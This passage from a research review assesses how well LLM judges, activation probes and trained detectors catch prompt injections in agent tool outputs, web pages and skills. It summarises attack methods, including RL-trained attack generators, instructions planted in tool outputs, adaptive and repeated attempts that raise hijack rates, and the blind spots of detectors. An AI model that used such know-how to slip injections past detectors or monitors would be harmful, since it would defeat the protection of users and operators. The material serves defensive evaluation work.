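A retention near 1 means the feature is about equally useful whichever dataset is missing. A value near zero means its usefulness came almost entirely from one dataset, and a negative value means it switched from signalling attacks to signalling benign text, or the reverse. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on the Llama model and 22 of 50 on the Gemma model. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

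Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were clearly more active on attacks than on benign samples, so they would have been hard to spot without leaving datasets out. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out.

When Fomin removed all 14 of these shortcuts from the Llama probe, the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points. The remaining features apparently carried much of the same information. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance.

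Fomin also tried seven remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Changing how much each dataset or attack category counted in training made results slightly worse, and balancing attacks against benign samples made almost no difference. Training the probe so that a second classifier could not tell the datasets apart gained 0.4 points overall, but results varied a lot between runs. The best remedy, deleting the shortcut features on the Gemma model, gained 0.7 points.

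Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered overall performance by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Without the dataset-identifying directions, detection improved by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. This suggests that some information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. That seems plausible for InjecAgent, where the text's place in a tool output marks the source and is also part of what makes it an indirect injection.

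### Fitting an untrained judge through its prompt

Fomin measured the drop of 8.0 to 16.5 points on trained probes. An LLM judge that was not trained on labelled attacks has no training dataset to leave out, so the figures don't directly apply to it. However, its developer can still fit it to a particular benchmark by rewording its instructions until it scores well.

Fomin's comparison shows how much a judge's prompt wording can matter. He ran Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four prompts on 10,054 texts from three datasets of indirect injections and three sources of benign text. The last column gives the precision calculated by formula for a case where 1% of inputs are attacks.

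| Judge's prompt | Detection rate | FPR | Precision at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safe-or-unsafe instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 32% |
| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 12% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 5% |

Naming the threat helped the judge catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. The security-analyst prompt seems mostly to have made the model more suspicious. With that prompt, the judge flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from BIPIA, which makes it unusable for an agent that reads email. Yet the prompt would look like the best one in many published comparisons. On a test that is half attacks, its F1 would be 0.88, against 0.62 for the prompt with three examples.

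A developer who tries several prompts and reports the best score on the same data tends to overstate how well the judge works on other data. One safeguard is to choose the prompt on some datasets and score it on others, which applies leave-one-dataset-out testing to prompt selection.

The basic prompt also produced the judge's 7.1% detection rate for indirect injections on the full collection. There it detected 21.5% of agentic attacks, Fomin's term for the InjecAgent attacks in tool outputs. At the judge's false-positive rate of 4.4%, the probe detected 64.9% of the indirect injections and 94.5% of the agentic attacks, again without training on the dataset under test. These results are weak evidence about stronger judges, because the model has only 8 billion parameters and had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room to reason. When Fomin's prompt asked for reasoning first, the model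 ran out of tokens on every attack before giving a verdict. In *PromptArmor*, GPT-4.1 detected almost all the injections in AgentDojo, though that is only one benchmark and not one Fomin used.

A benchmark may also appear in the general training data of a judge that was not specifically trained to detect attacks. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security products, describes this as almost certain for public injection datasets such as BIPIA, but does not measure it. It proposes testing with attack patterns written after the model's training cutoff.

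### Words and positions that resemble attacks

A detector may also rely on cues that many datasets share, so leaving out one dataset would not reveal the problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such cues: a text's position in the prompt, words common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics. The tests used only benign text, so every refusal or alarm was an error.

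Training data for defences against injected instructions often places the attack after the legitimate task, so a model could learn to distrust whatever comes later. To test this, researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked language models to answer both. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to ignore injected instructions. On general-knowledge questions, the Llama model with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The Mistral model with SecAlign failed to answer 1% of the first and 90% of the second.

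The Llama result may reflect how the second question was labelled rather than where it appeared. The published prompt puts that question in a separate section labelled as input, and StruQ trains models to give instructions priority over data, so the model may have treated the question as data. The Mistral prompt has both questions in the same section, so its result is better evidence of a position effect.

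Li, Yu and colleagues tested five trained detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contain three trigger words, which are words common in attacks. They then removed the words and tested the detectors again. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
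| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues write that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure compares the first two columns, but they contain different prompts, and those in the second column have three trigger words each. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. Removing the trigger words cut false alarms by 30 percentage points for ProtectAI, by about 10 for Lakera Guard and Prompt Guard, and by less than one for Deepset, which flagged most harmless prompts anyway. Trigger words matter for some detectors, but something else about these prompts caused most of Lakera Guard's false alarms.

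In the same experiment, Li, Yu and colleagues also tested LLM judges by asking the original Llama and Mistral models, without either defence, whether each prompt was an injection. The models flagged 7.1% and 2.7% of the prompts with trigger words, compared with 2.2% and 0.9% of ordinary ones. The rates for prompts with trigger words are much lower than those of most of the trained detectors, but they represent only eight and three prompts. The test also included no attacks, so the judges may simply flag very few prompts of any kind.

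The evidence on topics is weaker. The defended models scored lower on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which Li, Yu and colleagues attribute to topics missing from the defence training. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four average scores for the defended models match the averages from the two-question prompts, so the position effect may explain most of the drop.

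None of these experiments measured missed attacks, but they suggest how a detector could score well on a familiar test for the wrong reason. Le and colleagues note that the benign examples in several popular datasets are short greetings or simple factual questions, so a rule that flags words like "ignore" gets a high score. The same rule would miss an attack written in ordinary language and wrongly flag a programmer's question about ignoring whitespace.

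### One attack counted many times

A large collection of attacks may contain few distinct ones. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, one of Fomin's datasets, with one another. More than 45% had a near-identical counterpart, and 11% were almost exact copies. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems.

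Repetition distorts a detection rate because every attack counts equally, even when many use the same strategy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test attacks use one strategy and the other 100 each use a unique one. A detector that recognises only the common strategy scores 90%, although it misses 100 of the 101 strategies.

Software can remove near-copies before a test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of trained detectors, checked its sources for pairs of texts that shared at least 80% of their fragments. A check like this misses attacks that use the same strategy in completely different words, and automated attack tools may produce many of these.

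*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. Developers can then retrain the agent on the successful attacks to resist them. Against a small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks, PISmith succeeded on 69% of tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

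He and colleagues retrained Qwen and Llama agents on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. They then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful kind hijacked.

| Agent and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
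|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of four tests, but three of the four differences were only one or two tasks. The two Llama collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Only the Qwen results compare a much larger collection with a smaller one, and they point in opposite directions. The experiment shows that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it is weak evidence that they make it worse.

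The more direct evidence of repetition comes from an analysis of what the tools found. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details of the task. They turned each description into a vector x and looked for a small set of strategy vectors d₁ to d_K that could be combined to approximate it:

x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ_K d_K

Most of the weights γ have to be zero, so each description draws on only a few strategies. A language model then rated how fully the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

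This score should rise as a tool's collection grows if the tool keeps finding strategies that the separate attacks also use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against the Qwen agent and 0.35 against the Llama agent. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine measurements. A third tool, which He and colleagues rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The scores depend on a language model's ratings and on one set of comparison attacks, but they are consistent with the first two tools repeatedly rewording a few successful strategies.

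He and colleagues were training agents to resist attacks, and did not test a judge. But a developer who tested a judge on attacks from either tool would have the same problem, because the thousands of examples would cover few strategies.

### Testing with attacks made for the defence

Even a varied collection contains only what attackers have already tried. The US standards body NIST advises evaluators to also develop attacks against the particular system they are testing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that a new system may resist every attack from earlier tests and still have weaknesses of its own, which real attackers can look for.

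CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel service and chat workspace, although the team had not developed them there.

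CAISI also found that testing an attack only once can understate the risk. Across five attacker goals, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. LLM judges may have a similar weakness, since Le and colleagues saw verdicts change on identical prompts. Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on how many attempts the system allows.

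Attacks that adapt to the defence can also succeed much more often than fixed ones. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against agents that He and colleagues trained with their method. Attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries hijacked up to 10% of the 40 test tasks. Part of that difference comes from the tasks, which He and colleagues chose because simple attacks worked on them when the agent had no defence.

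In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that more than 400 people in a later competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A test of attacks that succeeded against less resistant models may therefore be a poor guide to what a more resistant system will face.

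## How many unfamiliar attacks do judges catch?

In published tests with indirect injections, LLM judges that had not been trained on the attacks caught from under 10% to 100% of them. Most of the low rates came from small open models, and most of the high ones from the leading companies' strongest models. But the tests also differed in the attacks' goals, the benign texts the judges had to let through, and where the testers set the threshold.

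### Two small judges on tool outputs

Liu built the test that comes closest to an input judge's real job of screening what an agent's tools return. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environment without a language model and recorded the 339 outputs, which are certain to be benign because nobody had planted an attack in the data.

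To get injected outputs, Liu put an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one, reran the same calls, and compared each output with its clean version. Liu labelled an output injected if it had changed and benign otherwise. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long passages into new lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one attack. Those outputs were labelled benign, and a detector that correctly flagged them would have seemed to raise false alarms.

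Liu used the same method on 675 τ-bench tasks, putting InjecAgent's instructions in the product names. For BIPIA, Liu inserted the benchmark's attacks into its clean emails, tables and code answers.

The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for the two judges and six of the fifteen trained detectors. The last two columns show the share of harmless tasks that each judge or detector would have stopped at its default threshold.

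| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | not reported | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not reported | 9.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
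| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |

The judges did reasonably well on the two agent benchmarks, but Horizon-Labs beat them on all three tests with about 4% as many parameters. Most of the older detectors did far worse than the judges on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo column covers three ways of presenting the attacker's instruction. The judges caught slightly more attacks (64% and 62%) when the instruction was presented in five other ways.

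The Llama judge's 55% on AgentDojo is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. Liu attributes the wide interval to a few high-scoring benign outputs. In the published counts, 144 of the 339 outputs changed when Liu planted an attack and 195 did not, so the 585 benign outputs in this test are the same 195 counted three times. One or two of those 195 therefore determine where the 1% threshold falls. The interval treats the copies as separate outputs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

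### Rankings that change with the benchmark

A team choosing a detector needs to know whether the best one on a public benchmark will also be the best on its own agent. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, a statistic that compares two rankings (and has nothing to do with τ-bench):

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they agree on the order of half the pairs, as random rankings would on average. When fifteen detectors were ranked by detection at a 1% false positive rate, τ between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so knowing which of two detectors did better on one benchmark was useless for predicting which did better on the other. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, τ was 0.28, which means the rankings agreed on about 64% of the 105 pairs of detectors. With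 only fifteen detectors, this could be chance.

False-positive rates carried over much better between the two agent benchmarks (τ = 0.67). But false-positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. An operator can easily measure false positives before deployment, without any attacks, by running a detector on the agent's own harmless tool outputs.

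PIGuard's scores on the BIPIA benchmark can mislead because PIGuard was trained on inputs from that benchmark. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) found PIGuard effective on BIPIA, with recall of 96% on emails and 94% on tables. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training, and 31% of its clean emails.

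None of the attacks in BIPIA's test half appeared in that data, and the table's 95.1% covers only those attacks. Including the training half would raise it only to 97.9%. PIGuard could therefore catch attacks it hadn't been trained on, but it had been trained on many others of the same kind, in the same kinds of emails and tables. Training on InjecAgent's instructions as short prompts did not help it catch them inside τ-bench's records, where it caught 52% of the familiar instructions and 56% of the unfamiliar ones.

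The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant datasets in its training data and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence is consistent with this, but Liu could check the training data of only two detectors, and the search would miss paraphrases because it finds only exact copies.

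This can't fully explain the judges' results, because nobody had trained them to detect injections in any format, and they still did much worse on BIPIA than on the agent benchmarks. The Llama judge's AUROC was 0.93 on AgentDojo but only 0.59 on BIPIA, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Attacks the judge was not asked about

AgentDojo's attacks all try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money or forwarding a file. BIPIA's attacks have more varied goals, and Liu reports results for each of its five groups of attacks. The Qwen judge caught over 60% of both groups of code attacks but almost none of the "task-relevant" attacks, which change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Sheltron showed nearly the opposite pattern, catching 87% of the task-relevant attacks and 16% of one code group.

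The judge's instructions, which ask about unrequested actions and tasks, probably explain part of this.

A second group of misses, on "task-irrelevant" attacks, is harder to explain this way. These attacks ask the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless task, which is exactly what the instructions describe, yet neither judge caught more than 20% of them. The instructions also tell the judge to let through "ordinary requests between people", and a harmless request in the middle of an email looks like one. Every trained detector except PIGuard missed most of these attacks too. The best of those was the first version of Prompt Guard, which caught 39%.

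Liu suggests also asking the judge about changes to the answer but didn't test this, so the misses could come from a badly chosen question or from a limit of the models. Fomin compared four prompts and found that wording can make this much difference, though partly by making the model more likely to flag everything, including harmless inputs.

Missing a harmless injected request may not matter much. If the injection makes an assistant add a line about the weather, the user is annoyed but loses nothing. Missing a task-relevant attack can matter more, because the altered answer may itself be the harm. For example, someone who asks an agent to summarise a contract may rely on a summary that the attack has changed.

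### Stronger judges on InjecAgent

Li, Huang and colleagues compared Jev with five much stronger LLM judges on tool outputs from InjecAgent. Of the 100 attacks, GPT-6 Astra caught 95%, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 97%, and three GLM models caught 98% each, all without a false alarm. On the same cases, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 64% with a 5% false positive rate, and Llama Guard 3 caught 30% with a 9% false positive rate.

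Liu's τ-bench test also used InjecAgent's instructions, and the small judges caught 54% and 78% of the attacks. This is the closest comparison between small and strong judges on the same kind of attack, but the tests differed in other ways. Liu set a strict threshold and used realistic benign outputs, while Li, Huang and colleagues counted any stated probability of 0.5 or more as an alarm. They also used only InjecAgent's "direct harm" cases, in which the attacker wants the agent to do something damaging, and small judges catch attacks with such goals fairly well too.

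### Newer benchmarks and a drop in detection

In Liang, Xu and colleagues' *CAITLYN* (2026), an LLM judge did perfectly on AgentDojo and much worse elsewhere. The paper is mainly about a defence that writes new detection rules after it misses an attack. For comparison, Liang and colleagues tested an ordinary LLM judge, which classified each text in a single call, and a second version with four worked examples in its prompt. They do not name the judge's model.

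| Attack set | Where the attack appears | Judge | Judge with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | tool output | 100% | 100% |
| ASPI | user's reply to a question from the agent | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| AgentDefense | not stated | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| SafeClawBench | user's prompt | 50.0% | 40.0% |

Neither judge flagged anything in the set of benign texts that all four tests shared. The worked examples lowered detection on every set but AgentDojo, which is a reminder that examples can narrow what a judge looks for. (In Fomin's test, examples had the opposite effect.)

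The 50% is weak evidence about how a judge would do on new injections in tool outputs. ASPI and SafeClawBench both date from 2026, about two years after AgentDojo, but they also put the attack somewhere else. Either difference could explain why the judge does worse on them. In SafeClawBench, the hostile text is in the user's prompt, so a judge can't recognise it as an instruction from an outsider.

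Liang and colleagues built a new set of 200 attacks, called *Emerging*, delivered through files, search results and web pages. Many of these attacks plant false information, such as a wrong address in a supplier's record, and rely on the agent to act on it. Liang and colleagues tested the judges in front of three working agents and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent | No defence | With the judge | With the judge and four examples |
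|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 76.5% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| Codex | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Hermes | 78.0% | 76.0% | 78.5% |

Of the 200 attacks, 160 worked when there was no defence, and nearly all of those still worked when a judge read the text first. The other defences in the comparison, including a trained detector and a set of text patterns, did no better.

These results reflect the limits of the question the judge was asked as much as the limits of the judge. A false address in a record contains no instruction to the agent, so it isn't an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, and a judge looking for instructions won't find any. To recognise the false address, the judge would have to know the right one or notice that the record contradicts itself. Operators can't rely on an injection judge to stop such attacks, however well it scores on AgentDojo.

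When Liang and colleagues let their system learn from its misses, it kept four new rules and the attacks' success rate fell to about 39%. This drop somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because the test included the 100 cases whose failures the system had learned from. Some families of attack still succeeded about as often as before.

### Injections from live web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of recent models as judges. Researchers write most benchmark attacks, but 83% of the injections in this collection come from live websites that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, kept each injection word for word and rewrote the page around it to remove personal details. They paired every attacked page with the same page minus the injection,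 so a judge can't tell the two apart by topic or layout.

Sixteen models, all given the same instructions, judged 18,350 test pages, half of which contained an injection. They saw the page but not what the user had asked the agent to do. The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. The detection rates are calculated from the published false-positive rates, accuracy and F1. The last column is calculated as if one page in a hundred contained an injection.

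| Model | Detection rate | FPR | Precision at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 6% |
| Jev | 92% | 13.7% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 7% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the sixteen judges, but it would stop an agent on one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 had a much lower F1 and missed one attack in five, but it would be more practical where attacks are rare because it raises fewer false alarms. Neither is good enough to block pages by itself in an agent that reads dozens of pages a day.

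The detection rates are probably too high for live attacks in general, because language models chose the attacks. A classifier and a list of text patterns first picked out about 1.15 million suspicious pages. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and Chen and colleagues kept the page if at least four of the six votes were yes. The test therefore left out injections that most of these models overlook, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested.

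The false-positive rates may also overstate how often judges would flag clean pages in ordinary browsing, because the clean pages tested are versions of pages that had looked suspicious. The rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Chen and colleagues accepted a pair only after checking, apparently with Claude Sonnet 5, that its clean page looked benign. The same model flagged a quarter of those pages when given the judge's instructions.

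Claude Fable 5.1 had a different problem: it refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. On the pages it classified, it caught about 90% of attacks with a 6.5% false positive rate. Counting refusals as alarms raises detection to 94% and the false positive rate to 24%. Developers have to decide in advance how to treat refusals, and a test that leaves them out will make such a judge look better than it is.

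Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. It caught 98% of the attacks in HTML at a 1.4% false positive rate, far better than any of the judges. But the detector had an advantage over the judges because its training and test pages shared a source and selection process. Familiar tests like this tend to inflate trained detectors' scores.

The detection rate for the same attacks depended on the format of the page. When Chen and colleagues converted the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, the rate fell by 14 to 16 points for three types of attack, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Some models did much worse with screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90% of attacks in its best text format and 25% in screenshots.

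### Malicious skills

Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. Anyone can publish one, and some steal passwords or run hostile code. Skills are harder to judge than tool outputs because they are supposed to contain instructions.

Results differ sharply between papers. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), an LLM judge caught all 78 malicious skills and flagged none of the 22 benign ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports that every judge it tested wrongly flagged at least 87% of benign skills.

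Much of the gap comes from the threshold and the size of the test. The 87% applies when the threshold is low enough to catch 99% of malicious skills. LLM judges tend to give only a few different scores, so catching the last few attacks can require flagging nearly everything. The other test had only 22 benign skills, so a judge with a true FPR of up to about 13% would still have a reasonable chance of raising no false alarms. *SkillScreen* used the much larger collection from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills from 13 public sources.

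Two other tests fall between these extremes. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a commercial scanner that uses a language model caught 92.7% of 3,944 malicious skills but also flagged 36.6% of 4,000 benign ones. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a plain judge on a set of real malicious skills and measured an F1 of 0.47. Giving the same model a structured account of how each skill's behaviour departed from its description raised the F1 to 0.68. Both figures are rough because the set had only 44 malicious skills.

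### Why the rates disagree

The table lists the main results for injections in content that an agent reads. It leaves out the judges that Le and colleagues tested, which caught 79% to 92% of attacks in messages to chatbots.

| Study | Judge | Attacks | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Llama-3.1-8B, basic prompt | indirect injections from several datasets | 7% | 4% |
| Liu | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | BIPIA | 8–15% | 1% |
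| Liu | same | AgentDojo | 55–57% | 1% |
| Liu | same | InjecAgent's instructions in τ-bench | 54–78% | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | not named | AgentDojo | 100% | 0% |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | five GPT and GLM models | InjecAgent | 95–98% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | live web pages | 11% | 1.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | live web pages | 80% | 4% |
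| Chen and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | live web pages | 97% | 14% |

Stronger models are better judges, which is the best-supported explanation for the differences in catch rates. Chen and colleagues gave all their models the same pages and instructions. On Markdown pages, Opus 5.5 caught about 77% of attacks at a 3.8% false positive rate (FPR), while Llama 3.1 8B caught 16% at 6.5%. Opus caught more attacks with a lower FPR, so a different threshold can't explain the gap. But model strength doesn't explain why one model's results vary so much. At 1% FPR, Liu's Llama judge caught 78% of the attacks in τ-bench and 8% of those in BIPIA. The attacks themselves must matter, and the way misses vary with the attacker's goal also suggests this, but nobody has tested the effect of changing only the judge's question on BIPIA.

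The choice of benign texts has a large effect on false alarms. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 100 clean texts in the InjecAgent test, where filler replaced the attack, but 14% of the clean web pages in *BrowseSafe++*. It caught about the same share of attacks in both tests. The instructions also differed, so the benign texts may not be the only cause. PIGuard's false alarms varied too. Mozilla.ai's comparison combined BIPIA's attacks with harmless prompts from an unrelated dataset, and the published precision and recall imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of those prompts. When Liu used BIPIA's own clean emails, tables and code answers, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of them.

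A badly matched set of benign texts can also hide false alarms, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied activation probes on six open models running AgentDojo tasks. The usual test takes its benign examples from other moments in the same attacked sessions. On that test, a simple classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a clean session. In applications seen in training, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments. Adding such moments to the training data cut this to 17%. An LLM judge that wasn't trained like the standard probes can't learn the same error, but poorly matched benign texts can still hide its false alarms.

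Liu also measured the effect of the threshold. At the default setting, the Llama judge caught 87% of AgentDojo's injections with an 11.8% false positive rate, compared with 55% when that rate was held to 1%. The Qwen judge caught 78% with a 6.7% false positive rate, compared with 57% at 1%. Much of the gap between the small judges and the near-perfect scores on AgentDojo could therefore come from the test's strict limit on false alarms. On BIPIA the threshold made little difference, and both judges caught only 16% to 17% of injections even at the default.

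A benchmark's age is a weaker explanation. The small judges did worst on BIPIA, which appeared in December 2023, before both AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Liang and colleagues found a drop on newer benchmarks, but those benchmarks also differ from the older ones in where the attacks appear, so the test can't isolate the effect of age.

It is mostly unknown whether judges do well because they saw the attacks in training. Liu's Llama judge was trained before AgentDojo was released, yet it did about as well on AgentDojo as the Qwen judge, whose training data is more recent. A judge can therefore reach a detection rate of around 55% without having seen the attacks. Neither this result nor Shi and colleagues' memorisation test on GPT-4.1 establishes whether prior exposure helps stronger models reach nearly 100%.

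None of these studies reports a leading model's detection rates separately for attacks from before and after the end of its training data, which would be a direct test. *BrowseSafe++* has the dates to do it, because Chen and colleagues recorded when the browser agent came across each live injection. They also found 133 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal in the first nine months of 2026 that had not occurred in 2025. But their published detection rates pool the whole period, so they don't show whether the judges did worse on the later attacks.

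## What do confidence and severity scores mean?

Many judges return a number with their verdict, and operators use it to decide what to block, what to let through and what to show to a person. The number can represent the probability that the input is an attack, the confidence that the verdict is right, or the harm a successful attack would cause.

Two examples with hypothetical figures show why these scores need to stay separate. In the first, a web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent to end its summary with a smiley. This is almost certainly an attack, so the judge gives it a probability of 0.98, but it would do no real harm. In the second, a supplier's email asks the agent to pay an $80,000 invoice into a new account. Suppliers do change banks, so the judge gives a probability of 0.05 and labels the email benign. If that probability is accurate, confidence in the benign verdict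 should be 95%. But the expected loss from paying is 0.05 × $80,000 = $4,000, which makes a phone call to the supplier worthwhile.

If p is the probability that an input is an attack, the confidence in a yes-or-no verdict is p for "attack" and 1 − p for "benign". An operator who blocks every input with p above 0.1 will block many that are probably harmless, but this can still be sensible if a missed attack would do serious harm.

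Some products define confidence differently. For a question with two options, Jev's formula gives a confidence of 0.90 when the more likely option has a probability of 0.95. A confidence of 0.7 on that scale means a probability of 0.85.

Other scales combine probability and harm in one number. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) grades agents' tool calls from 0 (worst) to 3, and both "likely mild risk" and "possible severe risk" score 1. The smiley and the invoice could get the same grade. TypeSafe's recipe for Jev has separate thresholds for probability and severity, but severity only matters once a probability reaches 0.35. The invoice email, at 0.05, would pass no matter how severe its rating.

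### Ways of obtaining a confidence score

If a judge answers "Yes" or "No", software can often read how strongly the model favoured each word. The model computes a raw score z for every possible next word, and the software converts the two relevant scores into a probability:

P(Yes) = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No))

This gives a fine-grained score, but many closed models don't expose the numbers it needs. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) could not get them from the GPT-5.4 service they used in *CorrectGuard*, and Li, Huang and colleagues could not get them for any of their five LLM judges.

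The method also works poorly if the model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model writes it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares guard models that moderate images and text. The reasoning model gave scores of practically zero or one 99.8% of the time, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. A model that gave only a label had smoother scores.

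Developers can also ask the model to write a number, as Li, Huang and colleagues did. This works with any model, but the numbers are often coarse, and some replies contain no usable number. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked LLM judges to write the probability that an answer to a question was correct. One judge's replies were unusable 21% of the time, and rewording the request without changing its meaning made the failure rate vary between 2% and 11%.

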